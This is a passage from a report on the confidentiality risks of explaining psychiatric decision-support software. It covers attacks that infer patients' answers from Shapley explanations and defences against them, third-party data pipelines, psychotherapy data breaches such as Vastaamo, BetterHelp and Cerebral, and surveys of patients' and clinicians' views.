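To reduce the attacker's 91% to 60%, the clinic would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6. His estimate of a patient's drinking would then be off by more than 50 units, but the explanation would be useless to the doctor. Even with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 39% of reports on this woman would rank alcohol above the suicide attempt, although the attempt counts for more. The clinic also has to draw the noise once and reuse it. If it draws new noise each time someone prints the report, an attacker with four copies can average them and identify more than 99% of the attempts.

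Clipping caps large contributions, and masking sets small ones to zero. With a cap of 0.5, the woman's report would show +0.50 for both alcohol and the attempt. A reader could tell only that she drinks at least about 25 units, but would still know about the attempt.

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging measurements of these defences in *DeepLeak*. They tested 15 explanation methods and searched for settings that leaked less, using clipping, masking and noise for methods with no settings to adjust. Membership leakage fell by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their utility on average.

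"Utility" here means that the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. Nobody tested whether a person could still use it, and a psychiatrist could find a perfectly stable explanation worthless. The data were small pictures of objects and traffic signs. The attacker was also unusually well equipped, with access to some of the training images, and practised by telling them apart from images of a different kind. When the attacker practised on images of the same kind, the attack found at most 0.52% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The defence may therefore have removed a larger leak than most attackers could exploit. Ben Hmida and colleagues say that their methods carry no formal guarantee.

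Rounding gave little protection in the tests by Luo and colleagues. When they allowed each contribution only 5, 10 or 20 possible values, an attacker with similar records did almost as well as before, though an attacker without them did worse. Rounding the woman's alcohol contribution to 0.6 still places her drinking between about 26 and 30 units. Showing only the most important contributions, as a screen that lists the "top three reasons" does, puts fewer facts at risk, but those facts are the easiest to recover. On the income data, the error was 8% for the top fifth of the inputs and 9% when the attacker had all of them.

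Coarser wording may work better. The clinic could combine the attempt and the alcohol into a single line, "clinical history: +1.32". A reader who knows drug A's formula could explain that number by either a past attempt and 28 units a week, or no attempt and about 55 units. The woman could plausibly deny either. But if the same report also gives the combined figure for drug B, +0.38, only the first explanation fits both numbers, so the reader learns about both the attempt and her drinking. The clinic would have to check what everything on the page reveals together. It would also have to give her doctor the two facts separately, because a doctor can't correct an error in "clinical history".

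Attacks on other outputs also show why all of a model's outputs should be checked together. A defence called MemGuard adds noise to a model's predictions, but in tests by Liu and colleagues, attacks that also used explanations still scored about 0.88 against it.

### Limits on access

Vendors often limit how many queries a user can make, which helps against attacks that need thousands. But Luo's attacks worked with 100 queries, and Hamdache's attack needs one query per person after about 30 initial queries. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts.

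For reports about other people, the useful measures are more ordinary. Oksuz and colleagues list identity checks, access only for staff who need the report, encryption, deletion after a set time and a log of who opened what. A clinic can also avoid storing full explanations by keeping the patient's inputs in her record, together with the model version and any random numbers used. The software can then recreate the explanation when her doctor needs it, and the vendor has no separate collection of explanations that could leak.

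These measures don't make the explanation worse, because the doctor still sees the real reasons. They don't protect against a doctor who misuses her access, or against a patient who posts his own chart online without knowing what it reveals. For most psychiatric clinics, they are still a better place to start than adding noise, which makes the explanation less accurate for everyone, including the doctor.

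### Applying the results to psychiatric software

The experiments described here mostly used images or general tabular data on income, credit, shopping and hospital stays, so a hospital can't use them to work out how much a particular psychiatric tool leaks.

Many psychiatric tools have few inputs and simple models, which makes membership inference harder but makes it easier to work out the answers of the patient whose result is being explained, as the two-drug example shows. Psychiatric data also contain many yes-or-no facts, such as a past overdose or a history of abuse, and an attack with an average error of 10% still exposes sensitive information if it gets those right.

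According to Oksuz and colleagues, there is much less evidence about speech and text, which psychiatrists mainly work with. A language model's written explanation usually states the sensitive facts outright, so the first risk is that the wrong person reads it. Tests on tables and images can't show whether such text also reveals things it doesn't mention.

A vendor could test its own tool fairly cheaply by entering a few hundred invented patients, deleting their answers from the reports, and asking an independent team to recover the answers, first from the recommendations alone and then with the explanations. The team should report its success separately for each sensitive fact, because an average could hide that it identified nearly every suicide attempt. Testing whether the team can tell if a patient's record was in the training data would require real training records, so the vendor would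 have to run that part on its own computers and release only the totals.

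## Cases in which third parties received psychiatric information

Hospitals often rely on outside companies to produce, store and deliver explanations. Every party in this chain of software and organisations, called an explanation pipeline, may receive something the patient said in confidence. A company that already holds the patient's answers in plain text does not need to infer them from Shapley values.

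### Who handles an explanation

Suppose the clinic in the two-drug example outsources everything it can. If a doctor asks why the software recommended drug B for the woman who once attempted suicide and drinks 28 units a week, up to seven parties could receive information about her.

| Party | What it receives | Does it need her identity? | How the clinic could avoid sending it |
|---|---|---|---|
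| Records system | Her whole record | Yes | It can't |
| Model vendor | The three inputs | No | Run the model on its own computers |
| Explanation service | The three inputs, and perhaps other patients' records | No | Calculate the contributions itself |
| Language model | The contributions, and perhaps her notes | No | Use fixed sentences |
| Log store | Copies of what the others send and receive | No | Log only times, versions and error codes |
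| Support engineer | Whatever the doctor attaches to a complaint | Rarely | Reproduce the fault with an invented patient |
| Auditor | Predictions and outcomes for many patients | No | Send totals |

Only the records system needs her identity, because it has to put the result in the right file. The clinic could send the vendor her three inputs under the label "patient 48213" and match the result to her name when it comes back.

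The explanation service may receive more patient information than the clinic expects, because Kernel SHAP needs a set of comparison records. If the clinic uses real patients for comparison, it sends their records too. The two-drug software is linear and needs only the averages of those records, so the clinic could do the whole calculation in a spreadsheet.

How much information the language model receives depends on the design. Kandala and colleagues want the written explanation to cite evidence for the model's reasoning, and the language model may have to search the patient's notes for that evidence. A clinic could instead send "reason 1" and "reason 2" with their sizes and fill in the words on its own computer, though a text that simple hardly needs a language model.

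Logs are easy to forget because people rarely read them until something breaks. If a log copies every request and reply, it becomes a second set of patient records. An engineer who can't reproduce a fault with an invented patient may need to see the real record, but clinic staff could show it on a shared screen instead of sending a copy.

### The Vastaamo breach

The documented cases below involved therapy notes, questionnaires, contact details and recordings, not explanations. However, an explanation contains some of the same facts and would pass through the same kinds of databases, web pages and letters.

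The Finnish psychotherapy provider Vastaamo left its patient database, including notes of therapy sessions, exposed to the internet from November 2017 to March 2019 (Hård af Segerstad, 2026, *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence*). A hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, stole the data in 2018. In March 2019 an attacker deleted the entire database and left a ransom message, but nobody notified the Finnish data protection authority.

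Patients learned of the breach in 2020, when the hacker tried to extort the company and then the patients themselves. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* puts the number of patients in the database at about 33,000, of whom more than 24,000 reported receiving demands. When many refused to pay, their therapy notes appeared online. Many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma.

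Digital Watch's *Finnish data breach exposed thousands of patients* reports that one victim, Meri-Tuuli Auer, described intense fear when she learned that strangers could read about her therapy. A lawyer for the victims told the court that people had contacted her firm to say relatives had killed themselves after the notes came out, according to the blogger Dissent (2024), who cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle in *Vastaamo victims' lawyer*. The lawyer's closing statement can't establish why each person died, but it is a serious warning about the harm that publishing such notes can do.

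In 2024 a district court convicted Kivimäki of nearly 21,000 attempts at aggravated blackmail and more than 9,200 counts of spreading private information, SecurityWeek reported. He denied the attack throughout. An appeal court sentenced him to nearly seven years in prison in February 2026. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reported in July that the Supreme Court had refused to hear his appeal and that police were looking for him. A court also convicted Vastaamo's former chief executive, but an appeal court acquitted him in December 2025 because no law had clearly required the company to encrypt its records or separate them from patients' names.

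Victims have had to wait for compensation. A court awarded one of them 7,000 euros in 2023, according to teiss, and others have sought more. The State Treasury's *How do the Insurance Court's decisions affect the processing of compensation claims* describes claims that are still pending.

Kivimäki could blackmail patients because he had both their notes and their contact details. If Vastaamo had stored these in separate databases, linked only by a random code, blackmail would have been much harder for someone who stole only the notes. *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research* (Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) recommends a similar division for research teams, with one person managing identities and another analysing data without them. A clinic could likewise store its system's explanations separately from patients' identities.

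### BetterHelp and Cerebral

BetterHelp and Cerebral are American companies that offer mental health care online. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, the companies gave away the data in their main disclosures themselves, without any hacker being involved.

BetterHelp's sign-up questionnaire asked people about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and the company promised to keep the answers private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp nevertheless gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest. It alleged, for example, that BetterHelp told Facebook which people had been in therapy before so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's advertisements to similar people. According to the FTC, BetterHelp also set no limits on how these companies used the data, and Facebook could use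 it for its own research.

TechRadar's *BetterHelp banned from sharing customer data with advertisers, social media giants* reports that BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook between 2017 and 2018, and that Facebook matched 4 million of them to accounts. Removing the names would not have kept these people anonymous, because an email address is enough to identify someone.

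BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million. According to the FTC, the final order bans the company from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to tell the recipients to delete what they received. The FTC later announced that about 800,000 people were eligible for refunds, which comes to less than $10 each. Deletion may also come too late, since a company that has already used the data for research cannot easily undo what it learned.

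Cerebral's disclosures came mostly from tracking tools, code that reports what visitors do on a website or app. The FTC alleged that these tools sent the names, prescription histories and other information of nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. A hospital should therefore keep such tools off any web page that shows patients their explanations. An advertising company could infer that a visitor has depression even from a page title such as "Why we recommend drug B".

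The rest of the complaint describes more ordinary carelessness. Cerebral sent over 6,000 patients promotional postcards, without envelopes, that appeared to reveal their diagnosis and treatment. From May to December 2021, it let former employees open medical records. A fault in its sign-in system exposed some patients' files to others who logged in at the same time. A decision-support system's explanation could reach the wrong person in any of these ways without anyone needing skill to obtain it.

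In 2024 Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million. Most of that was for refunds to people who had found it hard to cancel their subscriptions, not for the privacy failures. Its penalty was $10 million, but it had to pay only $2 million because it couldn't afford the rest. Both companies settled, so no trial tested the allegations against them.

### AI vendors and recorded sessions

An AI vendor that serves many hospitals holds data on all their patients, so one mistake can affect many people. According to HEAL Security, Xsolis, an American company whose software helps hospitals coordinate care, lost data, including treatment information, on 1,396,519 patients in January 2026. The attacker got in by phishing, or tricking someone into giving access. Awesome Capital's *1.4 million patients, 7 health systems caught in AI company data breach* (2026) lists the Mayo Clinic among the affected hospitals.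 Xsolis isn't a psychiatric company, but the same kind of attack could happen to a vendor of psychiatric tools.

Breaches at vendors that don't sell AI have also exposed psychiatric patients' information. Mindpath Health, a Californian psychiatry and therapy provider, had to notify 14,060 people after a breach at a consulting company it used, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Data Breaches Announced by Mindpath Health; Springfield Hospital; Lone Peak Psychiatry*.

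*Colorado behavioral health provider reports breach affecting 7,000* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes staff at an addiction service who copied clients' names, birth dates and phone numbers without permission. They took no medical notes, but anyone with the list could infer that the people on it were in treatment for addiction. Similarly, a log of patients whose doctors used an antidepressant tool reveals who probably has depression, even if it contains none of the tool's explanations.

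In 2024 a security researcher found a publicly accessible database belonging to Confidant Health, an American online provider of addiction and mental health care. SC Media reported that it held more than 120,000 files and 1.7 million activity logs, along with recordings of therapy sessions. Some of the logs seemed to come from chatbots or other AI. The company closed the database quickly, and the discovery doesn't establish that anyone with bad intentions had copied it.

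Some outside companies now receive entire psychiatric conversations as part of routine care. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, uses software from Abridge to record appointments and draft notes. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), clinicians say they tried and failed to find out where the recordings go and who can hear them. One social worker summed up the managers' answer as "We are compliant. That's it." Kaiser says that it records nobody without consent, keeps recordings for at most 14 days and doesn't use the data to train AI. If so, it could have told its own clinicians this without revealing anything about patients.

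Patients in California have sued two other health providers, alleging that staff used Abridge to record them without consent (Ars Technica, *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits*, 2026). The allegations concern general medical visits and remain unproven.

Disclosure to a vendor can damage treatment even if the vendor keeps the data safe. Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (2026) describes the case of Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas who asked for time to research an AI note-taking tool before agreeing to it. Halfway through the session, she realised that her therapist was already using it. The therapist later offered to stop, but Quinn had lost trust in her and found another therapist.

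A promise to delete recordings may not cover the transcripts. Berries, which sells one of these tools, says it deletes audio immediately but stores transcripts. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that therapists who correct an AI transcript can't always be sure their changes will last, and it is unclear whether the unedited version will also be kept, or for how long.

Sometimes a single employee sends data to an AI company by accident or for convenience. Loma Linda University Health (2026) announced that someone working on a study had uploaded a file with record numbers, birth dates and some orthopaedic information to an outside AI platform. Hawaii State Hospital's *Report of Security Breach* describes a worker at the psychiatric hospital who put a colleague's personnel data into the free version of ChatGPT to reformat it. Neither case involved psychiatric patients' records, but a doctor could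 expose them in the same way by uploading a SHAP chart to get a clearer version.

### What relatives told the clinic

Psychiatric notes also record what other people said and what the patient said about them. According to vpnMentor, the intake notes in Confidant Health's database named patients' children, parents and partners and described personal family matters. If a hospital sends such notes to an outside company's language model, it discloses facts about relatives who may never have heard of that company.

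An explanation can also reveal to a patient which relative gave information about him, as with the mother who reported her son's threat. Vaguer wording may not prevent this. Suppose a man lives only with his partner, and a tool that estimates his risk of violence gives "aggression at home" as a reason instead of "partner reports aggression". He will still know who reported him. A language model that searches the notes for evidence makes exposure more likely, because the sentence that best supports the prediction may be the one his partner wanted to keep secret.

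Leaving out that reason may not be enough. Imagine that the tool's calculation for this man is

−3.0 (baseline) + 0.8 (missed medication) + 0.5 (recent discharge) + 1.9 (partner's report) = 0.2

which is a 55% risk. If his copy shows the baseline, the first two reasons and the 55%, he can work out that 1.9 is missing. The reasons he can see would give a risk of only 15%, so he would know that something important was hidden, and he might guess who had reported it. His copy would have to leave out the numbers as well. The clinic could also print "This explanation may leave out information from other people" on every patient's copy, so that the sentence reveals nothing about any one of them.

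Keeping a report secret from the patient is risky because the report might be false. A partner in a custody dispute has a reason to exaggerate, and the patient can't correct an accusation he never sees. Before relying on the score, a clinician should ask him open questions about life at home and look for other evidence. She can do this only if her version shows where the information came from. If staff record the source of each statement in a separate field, the software can reliably keep it out of the patient's version, but with free text it has to infer what to leave out.

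Studies of patients who read their psychiatric notes can help measure this problem, but only if the researchers also interview relatives. A man who learns from a note that his wife reported him may not mention it in a questionnaire, and his answers won't show whether she stopped confiding in the clinic as a result.

### Running the software inside the hospital

The surest way to stop a company from misusing a record is not to send it. The two-drug software would run on any office computer. Language models need more powerful machines and staff to maintain them, but a hospital can run some of them itself because their developers publish the weights. It should first test the local model and the outside service on the same few hundred fictional patients, and count how many reasons each one makes up or leaves out. If the local model does worse, fixed sentences may still be better than either,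 since they can't include made-up reasons.

Records kept in-house can still be breached. The Vastaamo breach was of the company's own database, and the HIPAA Journal's *North Texas Behavioral Health Authority Data Breach Affects 285K Individuals* (2026) reports another large breach at a mental health provider. A small clinic without security staff may well protect a server less effectively than a big cloud company. The argument for local software is stronger for a hospital that already protects its records system properly, because local software avoids creating more copies for others to lose.

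### Removing names from notes

A hospital that has to send data out can remove the identifying details first. This is easy for three numbers but much harder for notes. Suppose a program catches 99% of identifying details, and a typical note contains 20 of them. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For a patient with 30 such notes, the chance that it catches all 600 details is only about 0.2%. A missed detail might be just the name of a town or the full name of the patient's husband.

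Ordinary facts can also identify someone when combined. In a town of 50,000 adults, knowing a woman's birth year narrows the search to about 400 people. If one in 20 of them is a nurse, about 20 remain, and if the note mentions her twins, there may be only one. A program that looks for names and addresses would leave all these facts in. It could be set to delete every mention of work and family, but the note is often about those things. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators warn in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026) that AI systems can identify people by combining de-identified data with other information.

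Removing identifiers is still worthwhile because it stops a curious engineer from recognising a neighbour at a glance. But a hospital should protect the de-identified notes almost as carefully as the originals.

### A different explanation for each reader

Kandala and colleagues propose a short summary or chart for the clinician, plain language for the patient and an audit trail for administrators. For the woman in the two-drug example, a clinic could produce something like this:

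| Reader | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Doctor | Drug B: 45% chance of stopping, against 63% for drug A. Main reasons: suicide attempt (hospital letter, 2021); 28 units of alcohol a week (patient, last week). |
| Patient's printed copy | We expect you to be less likely to stop drug B than drug A. Your doctor can show you which of your answers mattered. |
| Auditor | Patient 48213, woman, 30–39. Took drug B. Predicted chance of stopping: 40–50%. Stopped: no. |

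The short printed copy keeps the full reasons from anyone else who opens the patient's post, and she can still go through them with her doctor. If she takes the full version home, the clinic should warn her about pasting it into a chatbot for an explanation. The ethicist Dominic Sisti says of consumer chatbots that "all those chats can be discovered" (HCPLive, *AI in Psychiatry Raises Ethics Questions With Dominic Sisti, PhD*, 2026).

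The auditor's version gives a range for only one drug because, with the formula and the exact predictions for both drugs, he could work out that she has either attempted suicide or drinks 58 units a week, and the first is much more likely.

Separate versions don't help much if an outside language model writes them all. It needs the most detailed version to write the others, so the company that runs it still receives everything.

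### How long to keep explanations

Deleting data sooner limits how much a thief can steal. If a clinic produces 50 explanations every working day, a vendor that deletes them after two weeks has about 500 on file at any time, while one that keeps them for seven years has about 87,500. The FTC's orders against BetterHelp and Cerebral both require a schedule for deleting data.

Deletion doesn't help against an intruder who watches the system for months, and a hospital can't easily check whether a vendor has deleted its backups. Some record is also worth keeping, because a patient who sues her doctor may need to prove what the software told him. But if the clinic can recreate the explanation from her file, the vendor has no reason to keep a copy.

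### Auditing without names

If hospitals refused outside auditors to protect patients' privacy, they would also protect any vendor whose software secretly favours a sponsor's drug, because such commercial influence is very hard to detect from inside one clinic. But most of an auditor's work doesn't require identifiable records.

He can use only invented patients to test for discrimination and see which drugs the software tends to recommend, but he needs real outcomes to find out whether its predictions are accurate. He could write a program that compares the two and have the hospital run it on its own computers and send back only totals.

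Totals for small groups can still reveal information about individual patients. If a table shows that one woman over 75 took drug A and that one stopped, anyone who knows she took it can tell that she stopped. Hospitals usually hide small numbers, but this can also hide a bias against older women. They could instead give an auditor their combined total without revealing each hospital's count. Suppose three hospitals have 8, 5 and 9 such patients. The first two secretly agree on the number 100, which the first adds to its count and the second subtracts from its own. The second and third do the same with 40. The auditor receives 108, −55 and −31, which mean nothing separately but add up to the true total of 22. Real systems use much larger random numbers.

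If the totals look wrong, someone will have to read patients' notes to find out why. The auditor could do this at the hospital, using a small random sample with names removed, and take no copies away. The auditor should also check that the hospital counted a few randomly chosen records correctly, because a hospital that has paid a lot for the software may not want to find out that it is biased.

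## Surveys and interviews with patients and clinicians

Patients may want something other than a shortened version of the explanation their doctor sees. Researchers have asked psychiatric patients and clinicians about trust, reasons and records, mostly in separate studies and about software the participants had never used in real care.

### A survey of 992 psychiatric patients

For *Patient trust in the use of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems*, Perfalk, Bernstorff and colleagues invited 6,000 randomly chosen patients of the public psychiatric services in central Denmark to an online survey in 2023. Of the 992 who completed it, 330 had been randomly assigned to read four slides about decision support based on machine learning, 343 to read four slides about how psychiatric staff ordinarily make decisions, and 319 to read nothing. Everyone then rated nine statements from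 0 (totally disagree) to 10 (totally agree).

The slides on machine learning described how a computer learns from, say, 10,000 old patient records and suggests a diagnosis for a new patient. In an imaginary conversation, a doctor tells a patient with an anxiety disorder that a program has suggested depression, that the doctor is inclined to agree, and that more questions would help. The slides also stated that staff would always make the final decision and would use only models that had proved reliable.

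People who read this trusted such systems about 5% more than those who read about ordinary decisions, and about 4% more than those who read nothing. These differences amount to roughly half a point on each of the three trust questions. Their distrust was about 3% lower than that of the first group and 4% lower than that of the second. Among the distrust questions, the clearest change was a drop of about 0.8 points in the fear that machine learning would cause more errors.

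The slides gave patients general information rather than reasons for a recommendation. The imaginary doctor did not explain why the program flagged possible depression. The slides also omitted what happens when a model is wrong and which companies might handle the records, so they may have reassured patients more than they informed them. Patients answered immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted. A companion survey, *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services*, found that information also raised trust among psychiatric staff.

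Perfalk and colleagues asked patients whether it was important to be able to get an explanation of why a model recommends a treatment. The median answer was 10 out of 10 in all three groups, whatever they had read. It is easy to agree that explanations are important, but a patient might feel differently if the explanation took up half her appointment or included her drinking in a printout. Patients also worried that mistakes in their records would lead to wrong recommendations (median 8), and an explanation could help them find such mistakes.

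None of the nine statements was about confidentiality. The closest was about wanting to be able to opt out of machine learning, which had a median response of 7 among those who had read nothing and 5 among those who had read about it. Patients might want to opt out to protect their privacy or because they doubt the software, and the responses don't show which.

The study probably missed many of the people who worry most about privacy. To take part, patients had to enter their names and national identity numbers and let the researchers use data from their health records. Only about 17% of those invited finished. The researchers excluded patients in coercive treatment, who may have more reason than most to distrust psychiatric services. The slides seemed to work less well for people with psychotic and other disorders than for those with depression or anxiety, but the estimates are so imprecise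 that the difference could be due to chance.

### Trusting the person who uses the software

*Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* reports that participants tended to judge a relapse-prediction algorithm by the clinician using it. One said, "You have to be able to trust the person." Those who already had a good relationship with their team were more likely to find the alerts helpful, and past experiences of coercion also affected participants' views.

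Patients who have been detained may most fear what their own treating team sees. A relapse warning could lead that team to admit them against their will, even if the explanation is kept from insurers and software companies. These patients may care more about having a say in what happens after an alert than about who else can see the explanation.

For *Informing the development of a decision aid*, Müller, Schuster and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with eight inpatients, most of them with schizophrenia, and ten psychiatrists at two Munich hospitals. The researchers presented trial results on antipsychotics and asked what a tool based on them should do. Both groups wanted the psychiatrist, not the tool, to have the final say. Some patients preferred to leave the choice of drug to the psychiatrist, while others complained that doctors had hardly involved them in past decisions and that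 they had been heavily sedated as a result.

One patient suggested putting his doctor's report into the app so that it could estimate how a drug would affect him. He was willing to share confidential information for a more personal answer. However, nurses had helped to choose patients who could manage an hour's discussion, so the study did not include people in the most acute states.

### What service users say about their records

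*Attitudes of Mental Health Service Users Toward Storage and Use* reports a 2021 survey of 253 members of a Norwegian ADHD organisation. Of these, 75% were willing to share their records to help others with similar diagnoses, and 81% supported sharing records for clinical decision support. But 69% recognised that sharing carried privacy risks. In written comments, some feared that sensitive information would count against them in job applications or insurance disputes, or that clinicians would misjudge them because of an old illness.

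The Norwegian researchers conclude that, given this trust, sharing sensitive data appears "relatively unproblematic". That goes too far, since only about 7% of the members they could reach took part. Some of the most favourable answers were also about anonymised data, with 59% seeing no need to limit its use, whereas an explanation of a system's recommendation is about an identified patient. A patient may be happy to give researchers her anonymised record but not want her family doctor to read why software chose her drug.

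Earlier studies that the Norwegian researchers cite found more reluctance. In one, 47% of service users did not want to share records of their diagnosis, and 48% did not want to share records of substance use. In another, 63% of mental health professionals were reluctant to enter confidential or sensitive information into electronic records.

These figures measure willingness, not behaviour. Some patients who object to sharing a diagnosis will still tell their doctor everything, and the figures can't show how many people avoided care. The Arkansas librarian did leave her therapist over an AI note-taking tool, but she is only one case.

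### How missing facts change the recommendation

If the woman in the two-drug example is afraid of who will read her answers, she might deny her suicide attempt, claim to drink 8 units a week instead of 28, or both.

| What she hides | Recommended drug | Chance of stopping it, as shown | Chance given the true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 45% | 45% |
| The attempt | B | 40% | 45% |
| The drinking | B | 40% | 45% |
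| Both | A | 29% | 63% |

Hiding only her suicide attempt or only her drinking does the woman little harm, because the other fact is enough for the software to recommend the right drug. If she hides both, it recommends A, the wrong drug, with a prediction that looks reassuring. A patient who has attempted suicide but drinks only 10 units would get the wrong drug if they hid the attempt alone. If the woman left both questions blank, the software would still recommend A, but it could warn the doctor that the answers were missing, which it can't do when answers are false.

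Concealment distorts the formula itself less. Suppose half of the earlier patients who had attempted suicide denied it. They would make up only about 5% of those recorded as "no", so drug A's weight for an attempt would fall from 0.80 to about 0.75. This assumes that patients who deny an attempt are otherwise like those who admit it. If they trust doctors less and stop taking their drugs sooner, the software would underestimate the effect of an attempt even more.

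Clinicians cause the same kind of error when they leave a fact out of the record. They can correct for the omission themselves, but the next doctor can't.

### Which explanations clinicians trust

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists at the Danish online clinic whose records were used to train the therapy-assignment model. The psychologists tried the model on invented patients. They relied most on a display that drew each programme's probability as a shape, which was narrow when the prediction was certain and wide when it was uncertain. They also liked seeing the facts for and against each programme, and explanations based on the questionnaire totals they already used.

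In one case, all the questionnaire totals were low and the psychologists found it hard to choose a programme. The software's explanation drew attention to the patient's statement that he had a phobia, which several of them had missed. This supports the argument that explanations help clinicians notice facts. However, the recommendation was right, and an explanation of a wrong one could direct attention to the wrong fact just as effectively.

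One of the Danish psychologists trusted the model more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me". *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* also found that clinicians and caregivers were more willing to trust results that matched their existing beliefs. If clinicians trust software only when it agrees with them, it can't correct many of their mistakes. The Danish psychologists had no accuracy figures for the model. They may also have softened their criticism because their interviewer had designed it.

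All five psychologists considered it a serious limitation that the model could not read what patients had written in their own words. A patient's scores can clearly indicate depression while her text shows that the clinic can't help her. Including the text might improve the recommendations and the psychologists' trust in them, but text is much harder to de-identify than scores.

*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers developed a tool for antidepressant decisions with 14 American primary care clinicians over two rounds of interviews. The first version had a chart of the features behind each prediction, but one clinician found the features "a little random" and wasn't sure they would affect his or her actions. With so little time per patient, clinicians wanted fewer explanations and preferred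 to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on trials, a medical society's endorsement or colleagues' experience. The researchers replaced the chart with a link to information on how they had validated the model.

Clinicians became interested in reasons again when a result surprised them, such as a high risk of dropping out for an apparently ordinary patient. Jacobs and colleagues therefore recommend explanations on demand that show how the software's advice differs from standard guidelines. This would also help protect confidentiality, because sensitive reasons would appear only on request. But a doctor who asks only when surprised won't check a wrong recommendation that looks plausible. And a doctor who decides once to trust a tool isn't protected if a later update favours a sponsor's drug.

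The Munich psychiatrists thought more about what the patient would see. They suggested a decision tree or a filter that removes unsuitable drugs, and one wanted a tree "so that the patient can retrace how we came to the decision". The patient could also go back and reconsider which side effects to accept. But several worried that patients would fixate on a single recommended drug.

Some also wanted the tool to avoid dwelling on side effects, because a page full of warnings might put patients off every drug. Giving side effects less emphasis may be good for some patients, but a company could use the same argument to play down its product's harms.

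### Privacy in interviews with therapists

In *There is a Place for it*, Alotaibi and Sas (2026) interviewed 18 British counsellors and psychotherapists about AI in assessment, diagnosis and treatment. Twelve raised concerns about how software would store and protect personal data, while only three mentioned the need for a clear rationale and explanations in ordinary language. The therapists strongly resisted AI that makes diagnoses on its own.

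Alotaibi and Sas warn that how often a topic came up doesn't measure its importance, so the interviews don't show that therapists care four times as much about privacy as about reasons. Each interview also began with a ten-minute presentation that mentioned privacy as a challenge. All the participants had volunteered and were already familiar with AI tools for mental health.

Thirteen of the 18 therapists also saw value in using AI to gather and analyse personal information, such as traumas, money problems and family relationships. At least seven therefore saw value in this use and worried about data security.

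### Reasons, a human decision or control over data

The table compares what each group wanted. "Not reported" means the study gives no clear result on the point, so people may still have cared about it.

| Group | Reasons | Human decision | Control over data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 992 Danish psychiatric patients | Very important | Not reported | Mixed views on opting out |
| 253 Norwegian service users | Not reported | Not reported | Most would share, many with privacy concerns |
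| 8 German inpatients | Clear information on drugs and side effects | Yes | Not reported |
| 10 German psychiatrists | Steps that a patient can follow | Yes | Not reported |
| 5 Danish psychologists | Yes, including how sure the model is | Yes, especially before rejecting a patient | Not reported |
| 14 American primary care clinicians | Mainly when surprised | Yes, shared with the patient | Not reported |
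| 18 British therapists | Raised by three | Yes, especially for diagnosis | Data security raised by twelve |

The groups that discussed who should make decisions agreed that a person should. They differed more about explanations. Patients wanted to be able to get an explanation, while busy prescribers wanted one only occasionally. Software that can explain any recommendation, but does so only when asked, would satisfy both.

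No participant in these studies was asked to choose between a fuller explanation and stricter confidentiality. Researchers could offer the woman in the two-drug example a choice between two versions of her explanation. The first would mention her suicide attempt and her drinking, and her family doctor and the software company could read it. The second would mention only that she is less likely to stop taking drug B, and it would stay with her psychiatrist.

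Offering patients only these two versions would make them choose between explanation and privacy, a choice that clinics can often avoid. Researchers should therefore vary separately how detailed the explanation is, who can read it and how long it is stored. They should also include an option in which the psychiatrist gives the full explanation in person and nobody stores it. A statistical model could then estimate from many such choices how much each feature matters. For example, if full reasons add 0.6 to an option's score and storage by the company subtracts 0.9, the model would predict that about 57% of patients would give up the reasons to avoid the storage. This share would probably depend on whether the explanation mentions a sleep score or an overdose.

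Teenagers would be an important group to ask, because they may want reasons that their parents can't see. In *Adolescent, parent, and provider attitudes toward a machine-learning based clinical decision support* (2023), Gunlicks-Stoessel, Liu and colleagues showed a treatment-selection tool to clinicians, parents and adolescents with depression, in separate groups. They could add a question about this.

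People may also choose differently in a real clinic than they say they would in a survey. In a Chinese public hospital, patients' trust in AI services did not translate into a preference for using them, according to *When trust does not translate into service preference*. To see what patients actually choose, a clinic could offer them a full or a short printed explanation and count how many take each.

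A clinic could also measure directly whether sharing explanations makes patients withhold information. It would randomly assign patients to have their explanations seen only by the psychiatrist or also sent to the family doctor, and truthfully tell them which applies before they answer any questions. If 10% of the first group report a past suicide attempt but only 7% of the second do, sharing is probably leading some patients to withhold information that the software and the doctor need. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 2,700 patients.

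## Legal duties to explain and to keep confidential

The Danish patients thought it very important to be able to get an explanation, but the law gives patients a right to one only in some circumstances. In the EU, this right depends mainly on how much a human contributed to the decision. US federal law gives patients no general right to an explanation, although it encourages vendors to show clinicians how their software works. Researchers have paid little attention to these legal questions. Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health*, found that only six of 35 studies addressed legal or regulatory compliance.

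### Automated decisions in European data protection law

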